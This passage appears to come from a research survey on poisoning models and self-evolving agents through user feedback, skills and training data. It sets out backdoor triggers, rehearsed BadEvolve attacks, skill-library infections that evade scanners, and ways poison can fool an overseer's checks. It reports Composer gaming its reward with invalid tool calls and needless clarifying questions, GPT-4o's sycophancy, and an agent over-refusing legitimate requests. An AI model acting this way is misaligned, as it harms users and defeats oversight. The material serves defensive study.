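Sanderson and colleagues call the apparent weakness of each attack on its own the "single-attacker illusion". The description fits PPO better than DPO. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, poisoning 1.5% of the DPO pairs alone succeeded on 92.8% of triggered requests, while poisoning 0.5% of the first-stage refusals and 1% of the DPO pairs succeeded on 100%. The paper treats these as equal budgets, but the percentages refer to different data sets and may not represent equal numbers of items.

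DPO was easier to poison than PPO in these experiments, but Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF the further the target is from the reference. The two findings are compatible because a backdoor changes behaviour only when the trigger is present, so it may not count as a distant target. Their theory also assumes fixed features.

A clean training stage between two poisoned ones gave some protection. When a model went through poisoned fine-tuning, clean DPO and then PPO with a poisoned reward model, the PPO stage did not revive the backdoor. When the DPO stage was itself poisoned, the poison lasted into PPO. Some newer training methods score answers by automatic checks, such as whether a calculation is correct. Sanderson and colleagues consider these methods essentially immune to preference poisoning when one trusted provider runs the training, because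 there are no outside preference labels to corrupt.

They also tested two attackers who used different triggers and did not know each other's data, budgets or goals. In the PPO version, the first attacker's trigger had no measurable effect on the final model, and the second's had very little. The strong results came from one attacker, or a coordinated group, using the same trigger at both stages.

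The attackers in these experiments chose all their poison in advance. Watching the training might even have misled them, because the first poison would have appeared to fail in a test run after the clean second stage. An overseer who knew the trigger and ran the same test could wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

### If the attacker could come back

The experiment closest to a closed loop used a simulated agent on an 11-by-11 grid, not a language model. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) had the agent ask for comparisons of its moves while it was learning. Moving right was the best policy, but the attacker wanted the agent to move down. The attacker intercepted the comparisons and, whenever the agent had made any move other than down, replaced the result with one that made the move look worthless. As the agent learned to move down, it made fewer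 of the moves that the attacker needed to misreport, and the total number of attacks grew more slowly than the number of moves.

The loop therefore reduced the effort the attack required over time, although the attacker never looked at what the agent had learned. The attacker followed a fixed rule about each move, like the non-adaptive attacker in the theorem on reward poisoning, so the experiment does not measure how much an attacker gains by watching the agent learn.

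Yang and colleagues also tested a defence that repeats each comparison many times and raises the estimated rewards to encourage exploration. With this defence, the agent under attack made the best move 97.72% of the time, the same rate as the original method achieved without an attack. But their formulas and settings imply about 8 trillion repetitions of each comparison, of which the attacker could alter about 1.4 million. People could never supply so many comparisons, so the result is weak evidence about how the defence would work with human feedback.

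No published experiment appears to have let an attacker rate a language model's answers, wait for retraining, question the new version and then change its ratings. Hillel and colleagues describe deliberate manipulation of the feedback loop as "under-explored". Research on defences is thin even for fixed data sets. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) identifies a gap in work on attacks designed to produce a chosen policy. Any advantage an attacker would gain by watching the model being trained has to be inferred from the static experiments.

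These experiments suggest that watching the model would mainly help an attacker find out which ratings took effect. The same number of poisoned examples produced insecure code in 60% of answers but had no effect on open questions about invented animals. A static attacker who picked the wrong goal would waste all the poisoned examples, while one who could question the next checkpoint could switch to a goal that was working. Checking would take few questions. If a false answer now appeared 16% of the time, 100 questions would usually be enough to measure that rate to within about 4 percentage points.

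An attacker could also revise the prompts, since the old ones are much less useful once retraining has raised p from 50% to 90%. Anyone who chats with the new model can see this. An attacker who saw that the goal had been reached could stop, to save effort and leave less evidence, and start again if later clean training weakened the effect.

Delays between model releases limit these attacks. A provider that releases a model four times a year gives an attacker four chances a year to adjust, whereas a five-hour cycle like Cursor's gives more than 30 a week.

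An attacker will find it hard to know what caused a change in the model's behaviour, because the provider may have altered other parts of the training and other people's ratings also affect the model, as OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy in 2025 illustrated. The attacker could measure the new behaviour accurately and still attribute it to the wrong ratings.

The attacker also doesn't know which feedback the provider keeps. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected critical comments that users had made in real conversations. A language model classified only 48% of them as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. A provider that kept only those would discard about half of the comments, but a false factual correction might pass this filter more easily than an honest statement of personal taste.

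Automatic judges can also be unreliable at telling which feedback improves a model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model revise its answers with and without the user's comment, then selected cases where only the revision with the comment fixed the problem. A judge model preferred that revision in only 34% to 54% of the real cases. These figures are uncertain because the automatic check for whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human reviewers.

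How much dilution protects a model may depend on the training method. In contrast to the experiments with KTO and fine-tuning, *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves that, for its own method, the number of preferences an attacker must control in each round grows with the square root of the number of users, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. With 100 times as many users, the attacker would need to control about 10 times as many preferences per round.

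## Experiments on agents that learn from their own work

Most of the self-evolving agents that researchers have attacked learn by rewriting their skills, while their model's weights stay fixed. A process called the evolver turns records of past work into skills. For example, if an agent keeps miscounting spreadsheet rows because some are hidden, the evolver might write an instruction to check for hidden rows first.

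A skill is usually a text file that gives instructions and describes when to use them, but some agents store working code. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that search a shared library for the five skills whose descriptions best match the current task, read them, and write a new tool that goes into the library. Other systems store rules. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) tested a defence called SED, which writes a new security rule whenever its judge decides that an agent has done something harmful.

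Agents learn much faster this way than by changing weights through ratings. In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, a single batch of 40 task records planted a backdoor, and Noor and Jiang changed an agent's behaviour with one episode. Skills are also easier to inspect than weights, because a person can read them, and changes to them are easier to undo if the operator keeps old versions.

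A poisoned skill can look trustworthy. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Experience Becomes Instruction* that the skill really does come from the operator's own evolver, so it passes a check on who produced the file. *SkillJack* (2026) describes an attack that turns poisoned experience into a skill, and Wu and colleagues note that this skill survived when the poisoned record behind it was deleted.

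Some systems also share skills between users. SkillClaw, for example, pools sessions from many users and sends the updated skills to all of them, so one user's poisoned sessions can change how the agent works for everyone. Where each user has separate skills, an attacker has to reach other users' agents by another route, such as a hijacked account or a public source of tasks.

### Rehearsing on a stand-in agent

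Lin and colleagues designed BadEvolve, an attack that uses submitted tasks to plant a backdoor in the agent's skills. The trigger might be a certain reference in a table caption. In most of the experiments, the planted rule was to add a harmless marker to the agent's output. The agent learned from 20 poisoned tasks and 40 or 50 clean ones, so about 30% of the tasks were poisoned, a much larger share than in most experiments on language models.

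The attacker knows which learning framework the victim uses and has the clean tasks, so they can build a stand-in for the victim. They let the stand-in learn from a draft of the poison, test it on 40 other tasks, and have a language model revise the draft.

The obvious way to guide these revisions is to score each draft by how often the attack succeeds. With GPT-OSS-120B running the agents, this method had an average success rate of 28.8% across four frameworks and two benchmarks, one on editing spreadsheets and one on answering questions about Wikipedia tables. The attack never worked in three of the eight settings.

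The score was a poor guide because the attack can fail in four places, and a failure in any of them gives a score of zero. The evolver may leave the rule out of the skills, the agent may not load the skill that contains the rule, the agent may load the skill but ignore the rule, or following the rule may not have the intended effect. Fixing one problem can also create another. One revision raised the rate at which the rule reached the skills from 40% to 80%, but the agent stopped loading the skill that contained it.

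In BadEvolve, the attacker measures how often the attack gets past each stage, returns to the previous draft when a revision doesn't help, and keeps a list of failed revisions. With Kimi-K2.5 running the agents, this method averaged 79.6% success across the four frameworks and three benchmarks (the third asks questions about US Treasury documents), compared with 27.8% when drafts were scored by success alone. The method's lowest result was 59.3%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by 1.1 points on average.

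Both methods let the language model read the stand-in's skills and logs, so BadEvolve's advantage came more from sorting that information by stage and undoing mistakes than from having more of it. When Lin and colleagues removed the stage-by-stage scores or the list of failed revisions, success fell to zero in one setting.

Making the agent give wrong answers was harder, because the evolver normally keeps whatever leads to correct answers. On the Wikipedia questions with the A-Evolve framework, the trigger turned 80.0% of Kimi-K2.5's correct answers and 54.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's into wrong ones. With the Trace2Skill framework, it did so for 34.0% of Kimi-K2.5's correct answers.

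The attacker did not need to know which model the victim used. Lin and colleagues rehearsed the attack on GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Qwen3-235B, then used it against a victim running Kimi-K2.5, with two frameworks and two benchmarks. Success averaged 84.6%, compared with 81.9% in the same four settings when the rehearsals also used Kimi-K2.5. The difference is probably chance. Each individual result is an average of three runs, and many are close to 67% or 100%, as they would be if the attack worked almost completely in some runs and failed in others.

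### Attackers with other kinds of access

*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who cannot write anything false into the record but can choose which successes the agent learns from. The table compares this attacker with the others, but the percentages are not comparable between rows because each paper defines success differently.

| Source | What the attacker controls | What the attacker sees | Main result |
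|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 20 tasks, added to 40 or 50 clean ones | The framework, the clean tasks and everything inside a stand-in | The agent shows the planted behaviour in 79.6% of tasks with the trigger |
| *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* | The tasks behind 20 of 40 records | The agent's answers, which the attack doesn't use | 45.6% and 51.1% on two frameworks, about 70% on both with GPT-5.5 |
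| Chen, Jiang and colleagues | 3 of 30 task records | The installed skills | The planted behaviour enters the skill text in 91.0% of trials on SkillClaw and 61.5% on Trace2Skill |
| Zhang, He and colleagues | The choice of 15 genuine successes, and notes attached to them | The records to choose from | 17.9% to 95.7% of correct answers become wrong in the intended way |
| Wu and colleagues | 8 of 240 skills in a shared library | Nothing about the victim | Agents copy the malicious pattern into new skills in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks |
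| Noor and Jiang | One hidden instruction in material the agent reads | No view of the defence needed | Success on legitimate requests falls from 100% to 36%, or to 52% in a second batch |

In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, the attacker is an ordinary user who follows a fixed recipe and does not rehearse. The poisoned tasks lead the agent to perform an extra action and state the rule behind it, so the evolver finds the same rule in many records. The success rates look modest partly because the paper counts an attack as successful only if the agent also completes the original task. On Trace2Skill, the agent completed 52.2% of the tasks with the trigger, and in 51.1% it both completed the task and did what the attacker wanted. Writing the rule directly into the skill file, which an ordinary user can't do, had a success rate of 51.7%. On the other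 framework, SkillOpt, poisoning five records in a batch of 40 gave a success rate of 39.4%, and the backdoor survived five later rounds of clean learning with no steady decline.

Repetition matters because the evolver looks for lessons that recur. Chen, Jiang and colleagues found that when one record in a batch of 30 was poisoned, the planted behaviour reached the skill in 5 of 25 trials. With two poisoned records it did so in 21 trials, and with three in all 25. Three records still worked in 22 of 25 trials when the batch grew to 100. As in the experiments on language models, the number of poisoned items mattered more than their share. When the records did not present the behaviour as the reason the task succeeded, it reached the skill in only 8 or 11 of 25 trials.

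These trials measured what the evolver wrote, not what an agent then did. The researchers used harmless versions of the malicious instructions and never ran them. They also switched off two optional quality checks in SkillClaw, so the attack might succeed less often in a deployment that used them.

True records can also do harm. In one benchmark used by Zhang, He and colleagues, the agent must judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. Finding the second sentence's words in the first is sometimes a good clue and sometimes a misleading one. The attacker picks successes in which a shortcut like this worked and attaches notes crediting the shortcut. An agent that learned from these records applied the shortcut where it did not work, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 24%. Without the notes, accuracy was 96%, so selecting the records was not enough by itself to lower accuracy in this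 test. Few outsiders could choose an agent's training successes or annotate them, so an insider or a data supplier is better placed than a user to carry out this attack.

The attacker in *EVOMAL* only has to publish skills. This is realistic, since an audit cited in the paper found 157 deliberately malicious skills among 98,380 in public marketplaces. An agent may copy malicious code from a planted skill while using it as a model for a new one, then save and run the result under a new name. The attack can therefore work even if the agent never runs the planted skill. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied plain malicious code in 11.1% of tasks, and adding comments and structure that made the code look required raised the rate to 41.8%.

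When the attacker wrote descriptions to suit one type of task, the highest copying rate was 86.7%, measured on only 15 tasks. Harmless versions of the same skills scored 46.7% on the same measure, so the attack itself accounts for about 40 percentage points.

Agents can then copy the copies. Wu and colleagues estimate the number of new infected skills that each infected skill produces per round as

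ρ = c × q × φ

where q is the number of times agents retrieve the skill, c is the chance that an agent copies it after retrieving it, and φ is the share of new skills that stay in the library. If ρ is below 1, the infection dies out. In a test of this, the researchers replaced half of the library in each round and removed the planted skills after the first. Five rounds later, Qwen3-Coder-Next was still writing infected skills in 68% of tasks, and three of the six models remained infected. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied most often but recovered immediately, because its skills were too specific for later tasks to retrieve. The formula had predicted a lasting infection for this model, so it is only a rough guide.

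Noor and Jiang used a defence's correct decision to make an agent refuse legitimate requests. A hidden instruction told the agent, which worked in a simulated Slack workspace, to add an outsider to a private channel. When the agent obeyed, SED's judge rightly marked the episode as harmful, but the resulting rule could cover any request to add or invite people. The agent then refused many such requests from legitimate users, while its performance on other tasks and its protection against the original attack did not change. Ordinary use later brought its success rate on these requests back up to about 60% to 65%, but the rule stayed in memory.

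This attack works only on an agent that obeys the hidden instruction. Nemotron and gpt-oss-120b obeyed it, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted, which left SED with no harmful episode to learn from. Five more direct attacks on SED also failed, including false evidence meant to fool the judge. But the judge sometimes marked harmless actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful, so an overly broad rule can arise without an attacker.

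### Which defences helped

Inspecting the skills was unreliable. A code scanner flagged all eight of the skills that Wu and colleagues planted, but only two after a one-line change. A classifier for hidden instructions also flagged all eight, but it flagged 47% of the harmless skills in the library too. It caught only 11% of the 275 infected skills that agents wrote themselves. A list of the planted skills' names caught none of the 275, because the agents had chosen new names.

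Built-in safeguards did not consistently protect models against the query-only attack. In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, the attack's success rate fell from 53.9% to 43.3% with the safeguard version of GPT-OSS-20B but rose from 47.8% to 51.7% with the safeguard version of GPT-OSS-120B.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues instead checked where the evidence for a lesson came from. Their filter required support from at least three users and penalised records with very similar wording. It blocked the attack in all 25 trials where the attack had previously succeeded, and it accepted the one genuine lesson they tried. One lesson is too few to estimate how often the filter would reject useful ones, and an attacker with several accounts might be able to imitate independent users.

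Wu and colleagues cut the copying rate to at most 6.7% with a short instruction telling agents not to reproduce code labelled as compulsory, with no significant loss in completed tasks. The rate also stayed low when they disguised the attack. Because this protection depends on the model obeying the instruction, they also propose keeping agent-written skills out of the searchable library until a curator signs them. They prove that this stops copies from spreading, whichever model the agent uses, if nobody can forge the signature. An agent could still copy a planted skill that was already in the library, and waiting for a curator would slow learning from experience.

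Noor and Jiang tried two ways to narrow SED's rules. In the first, they showed the rule-writing model a similar but legitimate request alongside the attack. In the second, they automatically tested each new rule on invented legitimate requests and had the model rewrite it if it was too broad. With Nemotron, success on legitimate requests rose from 52% to 82% with the first method and 88% with the second. With gpt-oss-120b, it rose from 44% to 72% with the first and 60% with the second. Neither method weakened protection against the original attack. The agent still refused some legitimate requests even when the rule was narrow enough, because it applied the rule too cautiously.

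Lin and colleagues tested no defence. Zhang, He and colleagues did not run a separate defence experiment, but they report that the records they selected passed verification and a check of their wording. This is to be expected, since the records were of real successes.

### Rehearsal compared with watching the victim

No attacker in these experiments revised the poison after seeing what the victim had learned, so the experiments don't directly compare rehearsing on a stand-in agent with observing the live one. BadEvolve suggests that rehearsal can give an attacker most of what an outside observer would learn, and in some ways more. A user who tries the trigger on a live agent sees only whether the attack worked, while an attacker using a stand-in can also see whether the rule reached the skills and whether the agent loaded them.

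The attacker can also make mistakes safely in rehearsal. Lin and colleagues tested an initial draft and up to five revisions, with five learning runs for each, or about 30 runs in all. In one rehearsal, two of the five revisions cut success almost to zero, and the attacker went back to the previous draft. An attacker working on a live agent would have to wait for it to learn each time, would leave evidence of failed attempts, and could not restore the agent's earlier skills after a bad revision.

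Watching the victim's training would help an attacker more if the stand-in were a poor match for the victim. Every stand-in in BadEvolve used the victim's framework and learned from the same clean tasks. The framework can greatly affect whether an attack works. When Lin and colleagues tried the fixed query-only recipe on the Wikipedia questions, it succeeded 95.7% of the time with the A-Evolve framework and never with SkillGrad. Chen, Jiang and colleagues got an instruction to weaken safety checks into 97.3% of skills on SkillClaw but only 18.7% on Trace2Skill. Their records for Trace2Skill described failures, which the framework examined to find what had been missing, and weakening a safety check seldom looked like the solution.

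Zhang, He and colleagues also found that earlier attacks could fail on particular frameworks. In a preliminary test of two attacks on two frameworks, only 3 of 36 attempts got the complete behaviour into a skill. One of those attacks failed in all nine attempts on Trace2Skill, but had a 93.6% success rate there in one of the paper's main experiments. Results therefore also depend on the test set-up, and a rehearsal that differs from the real set-up could mislead the attacker. Trying the trigger on the live agent afterwards would take little effort and show whether the attack had worked, though no paper tested a rehearsal followed by this check.

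An operator who kept the model secret would have had no protection against BadEvolve. Keeping the framework and the clean tasks secret might help, but nobody has tested an attack rehearsed on a stand-in that lacked them. Several of the frameworks are open source, so an attacker who did not know which one the victim used could rehearse on each and look for poison that worked on most of them. Secrecy would help even less against the attackers who did not rehearse, because the ordinary user with a fixed recipe never saw the agent's skills, and the publisher of malicious library skills knew nothing about the agents that copied them.

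## What has been observed in deployed systems that learn from users

Records from deployed systems show which poisoning attacks people have actually tried, beyond those shown to be possible in the laboratory. Most of the records come from the companies that ran the systems. These records tend to describe the attack or the damage but not what the attackers could see, so it is hard to tell whether any attackers were adapting to the system's behavior.

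### False spam reports in Gmail

When Gmail users mark a message as spam or as legitimate, they give Google data for its spam filter. According to Google's account in *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate, hoping to change what the filter classifies as spam. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

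These were real attackers with a commercial motive, and they poisoned the feedback of a widely used product. Bursztein does not report whether any of the four attempts let more spam through.

The spammers could probably have checked whether their mislabelling was working by opening a Gmail account, sending it a message and seeing which folder the message landed in. Bursztein writes that attackers constantly probe classifiers in similar ways, and that black-market services will test a malicious file against every antivirus product. A group that mislabelled messages, sent itself test messages and then changed its labels would be an adaptive attacker. But Bursztein describes probing and mislabelling as separate attacks and does not say that any group combined them. The four attempts in a few months could have come from one group that kept adjusting its method or from several groups that had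 the same idea.

His advice assumes that attackers benefit from seeing results. He recommends giving them as little feedback as possible, delaying it, and limiting how often they can test the system. He notes that such limits lead attackers to buy extra accounts and internet addresses on black markets. To limit mislabelling, he suggests capping how much of the training data any small group of users can supply, but he gives no measurements of how well this works.

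### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated the way young Americans talk, on Twitter in March 2016. It was soon posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust. The BBC reported in *Tay* that Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people".

Tay's attackers could see their effect unusually well because Tay replied in public. They could read the result of one message before writing the next, and could copy whatever had worked for other people. It is less clear that they changed anything Tay had learned. Users could ask Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning, and The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) attributes some of the offensive posts to such requests.

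eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay progressing from parroting users to writing offensive posts of its own. This does not prove that Tay was learning after launch, because a chatbot can produce an offensive reply from the current conversation or from text it learned before launch.

There are two better reasons to think that it was. Tay's website told visitors that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as IBTimes UK reported in *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. MITRE, a US non-profit, also lists Tay as a case of data poisoning in *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. By MITRE's account, Tay used its conversations as training data, attackers used the repeat function to fill that data with abuse, and Tay then produced similar language unprompted in conversations with people who had taken no part in the attack.

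If MITRE is right, attackers could watch how Tay responded to their messages and use what they saw to steer it. Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw, and it is unclear from these accounts whether Tay's weights changed during those hours or it stored users' phrases and reused them. Microsoft also deleted as many as 96,000 of Tay's posts, so outsiders lost much of the public record that might have settled the question.

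### A coding model retrained every few hours

In 2026 Cursor was training Composer, its model for writing and editing code, on the behaviour of the people using it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current checkpoint and turns their responses into rewards. Each cycle draws on billions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.
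2. Cursor calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
3. The new version goes through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint, and its users supply the data for the next cycle.

Cursor does this because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer. The short cycle also helps training, because rewards are most useful for adjusting the model that received them, and older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

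Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues report these results without sample sizes. Cursor had first used the method of learning from users on Tab, its feature for suggesting a programmer's next edit. Jackson and colleagues call the method "highly effective" for Tab but give no figures.

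The gains suggest that ordinary use can measurably change a model in this kind of loop, but Jackson and colleagues call the signal noisy and say they need large batches to make progress. A dishonest user who generated a million tokens in a cycle of two billion would supply 0.05% of the data. Souly and colleagues poisoned models with a share that small, but their attacker had more control over the data than a Cursor user has.

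Cursor does not mention any attack on this system, but training exposed two flaws in the reward. One involved the tool calls that Composer makes to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

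The other flaw was in the part of the reward that depended on edits. Composer received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Uncorrected, this would have steeply reduced the share of responses with edits. Jackson and colleagues say they caught the problem through monitoring and then changed the reward. They do not say whether the tests before release had missed it.

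Nobody planned either exploit. Each checkpoint produced new behaviour, and the next did more of whatever the reward favoured, so training found weaknesses by trial and error, much as an adaptive attacker might. But it had a large advantage over an outsider, because training uses the reward for every example, while a user sees only how the released model behaves.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users complain when the model fails them, which alerts developers to the exploit. The argument is good as long as users are honest, but Jackson and colleagues don't discuss users who deliberately send misleading signals. Cursor was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Fewer people would supply the feedback for each version, so one dishonest employee could have more influence over it.

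### Ratings that changed ChatGPT without an attack

OpenAI has updated ChatGPT much less often. In the year after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. The update it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

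OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

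The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the effect came from ratings. The episode is still evidence from a commercial product that ratings from ordinary users can help change how a model behaves, which the experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* could not provide. It is not evidence of an attack, because the raters were apparently giving their honest opinions. A mild preference that many of them shared was enough to contribute to the problem.

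OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small number of trial users seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to release it.

That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped to train the model. If users' ratings push a model towards flattery, users in the trial are likely to rate the result highly too. A model altered by a campaign of false ratings might pass such a trial for the same reason, if the attackers' accounts were in the test group or if honest users liked the change.

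OpenAI began releasing the update on a Thursday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had several days to query the faulty model and see how it behaved, but they could not know that ratings had contributed to the fault until OpenAI explained it on 2 May.

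### Organised poisoning in 2026

Some people now openly try to corrupt AI systems. They aim to feed future models so much false or misleading material that the models become less useful, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. AdNews's *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported in August that one such group on Reddit, created in January, had 46,000 followers.

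The group's best-known success was a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. For a time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the story to people who asked whether the president was dead. The summary appears to have since been corrected.

The posts affected a live search answer, and this does not require any training. A search assistant can find pages when someone asks a question and summarise them, so a false post can change the answer without changing the model's weights. Correcting or removing the source can then be enough to correct the answer. The people who wrote the posts could check the effect with a single search, and could have written new ones if the first had failed.

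Attackers can also influence an assistant's answers without retraining the model. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, describes attacks that plant a false fact or instruction in an assistant's stored memory, where it may affect other conversations weeks later. An operator who finds the false entry can delete it without changing the model.

Changing a future model's weights is much harder to do and to observe. The developer has to collect the posts, the posts have to pass its filters and influence the model, and the people who wrote them have to wait for the model's release to see any result. Hu and colleagues showed in the laboratory that poisoned web text can plant a backdoor in an agent. The reports about the Reddit group don't show that it has achieved anything similar.

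The group could easily write 250 documents, which was enough to poison a model in experiments by Souly and colleagues. But those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger. A collection of unrelated jokes and false stories would not push a model in any single direction.

Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the content was clearly satire. It also said recent improvements in detecting coordinated fake behaviour were blocking 23 million views of spam a day. A program that collects text for training might not detect the satire, even if human readers do.

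Other attackers may target developers who download training data or finished models. In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published a report on this risk to coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to malicious commands running on a user's computer. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the danger of poisoned checkpoints in the laboratory, with an attacker who gives up all control once the model is published.

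That attacker trains the model and so can watch the whole process, but cannot respond to anything that happens after a victim downloads it. Someone who supplies datasets does not see the victim's training, but could examine the resulting model and publish a revised dataset.

Small changes to a model's weights could also create a backdoor, according to Microsoft research covered in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026). Microsoft said it had not yet seen this technique used in the wild.

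### Whether anyone has adapted to successive checkpoints

None of these cases shows an attacker adjusting to successive checkpoints of a language model.

| Case | What outsiders tried to do | What changed | What they could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Make it post abuse | Its posts, and possibly what it had learned | Its replies, immediately |
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Get spam past the filter | Not reported | Where their own test messages landed |
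| GPT-4o, 2025 | No attack reported | The model's behaviour | Each released version |
| Cursor, 2026 | No attack reported | The model's weights, every few hours | Each released version |
| DuckDuckGo, 2026 | Spread a false story | A search summary | The summary |

The people who attacked Tay and Gmail could see some of their effect, but there is no record of those attackers across successive versions of either system. No attackers have been reported for GPT-4o or Composer, though each had a series of versions that anyone could query.

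The lack of reports is weak evidence that such attacks have not happened. To recognise one, an investigator would have to find accounts that gave false ratings, questioned the next version of the model about the same subject and then changed their ratings. Only the provider holds those records, and an attacker could use some accounts for rating and others for asking questions. The change in the model might also be hard to notice. OpenAI took about two days to recognise a fault that affected conversations on all kinds of subjects, and a false claim about one company's finances would attract much less attention.

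Companies may also choose not to publish what they find. Microsoft did not publish the details of Tay's flaw, and Google described the attacks on Gmail without giving their results. Most attackers have no reason to publicise a success either, since the provider could then undo it. The Reddit group is an exception because it works publicly.

A lack of public reports is weak evidence that no such attack has happened if the public would be unlikely to hear about one. Suppose someone put the chance that an attack had happened at 20%, and the chance that the public would have heard about it if it had at 10%. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to about 18%. If the chance of hearing about it were 90%, the estimate would fall to about 2%.

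Such attacks have also had little time to happen, because providers only recently began retraining language models on user behaviour several times a day. A provider could produce much better evidence by searching its logs for users who changed their ratings after testing a new release. Neither OpenAI nor Cursor mentions such a search in the accounts described here.

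## Defences with proved limits on the damage

A certificate is a proved limit on the harm that any attacker within a stated budget can do. For it to be useful, the budget has to match what an attacker could really do. A limit proved for 500 false items means little if one person can submit 5,000. The proof also has to account for everything the attacker sees, and it has to cover the learner in use, because a proof about a small linear model does not carry over to a language model.

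Most certificates assume a static attacker. Bose and colleagues describe their method as the first general way to prove limits on the damage from an attacker who watches the training and reacts.

### A limit on what a watching attacker can do

They treat the attack as a Markov decision process, as Zhang and colleagues do, but the state is the current model alone, and the attacker has only a fixed chance e of supplying each item, chosen from an allowed set. If ℓ(θ) is the harm that model θ does, the attacker wants to maximise the average harm over an endless run:

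ρ = limit, as T grows, of (1/T) × E[ℓ(θ₁) + ℓ(θ₂) + … + ℓ(θ_T)]

The attacker can do as well with a fixed rule that depends only on the current model as with any other strategy. Under such a rule, training settles into a steady state, in which the weights keep moving but the share of time they spend in each region stays the same. The worst attack is the rule whose steady state does the most harm. Finding that rule is a linear program, a problem with a linear goal and linear constraints. The program has at least one unknown for every possible model, which is too many for any computer to solve it directly.

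Bose and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives a limit without solving the program. Take any function λ that assigns a number to each model. Then

ρ ≤ the maximum over θ and a of [ℓ(θ) + E λ(θ′) − λ(θ)]

where a is the item the attacker has ready and θ′ is the next model. The average E covers both the honest data and the chance that the attacker gets to act.

Any λ that stays within finite limits gives a valid bound, because its changes average out to zero over a long run. When the changes are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the last value minus the first. Divided by the number of steps, this difference shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. Adding the change in λ to the harm at every step therefore leaves the long-run average harm unchanged. The right-hand side is the largest value that harm plus the change in λ can take in one step, so the average harm cannot exceed it. This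 holds however the attacker chooses a, so the bound covers attackers who see everything and plan any number of steps ahead.

A bad choice of λ gives a limit that is true but useless. If λ is zero everywhere, the theorem says only that the average harm cannot exceed that of the worst possible model. The earlier worked example, in which a learner estimates an average, shows what a better choice can do (the calculation is this text's own). The harm is x², h is 0.1, and the attacker may supply +1 or −1. With λ = Ax², the quantity to maximise is

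x²(1 − 0.19A) + 0.18Ae|x| + 0.01A

If A is 5.26 or less, this grows indefinitely as x grows, so the theorem gives no useful limit. With 1% of items poisoned, setting A to 6 gives a limit of 0.060, and the best value of A, about 5.37, lowers it to 0.0549. The attacker who always pushes outwards achieves 0.0544, so that limit is almost exact. With 20% poisoned, the best limit of this form is 0.118 and the attack achieves 0.105.

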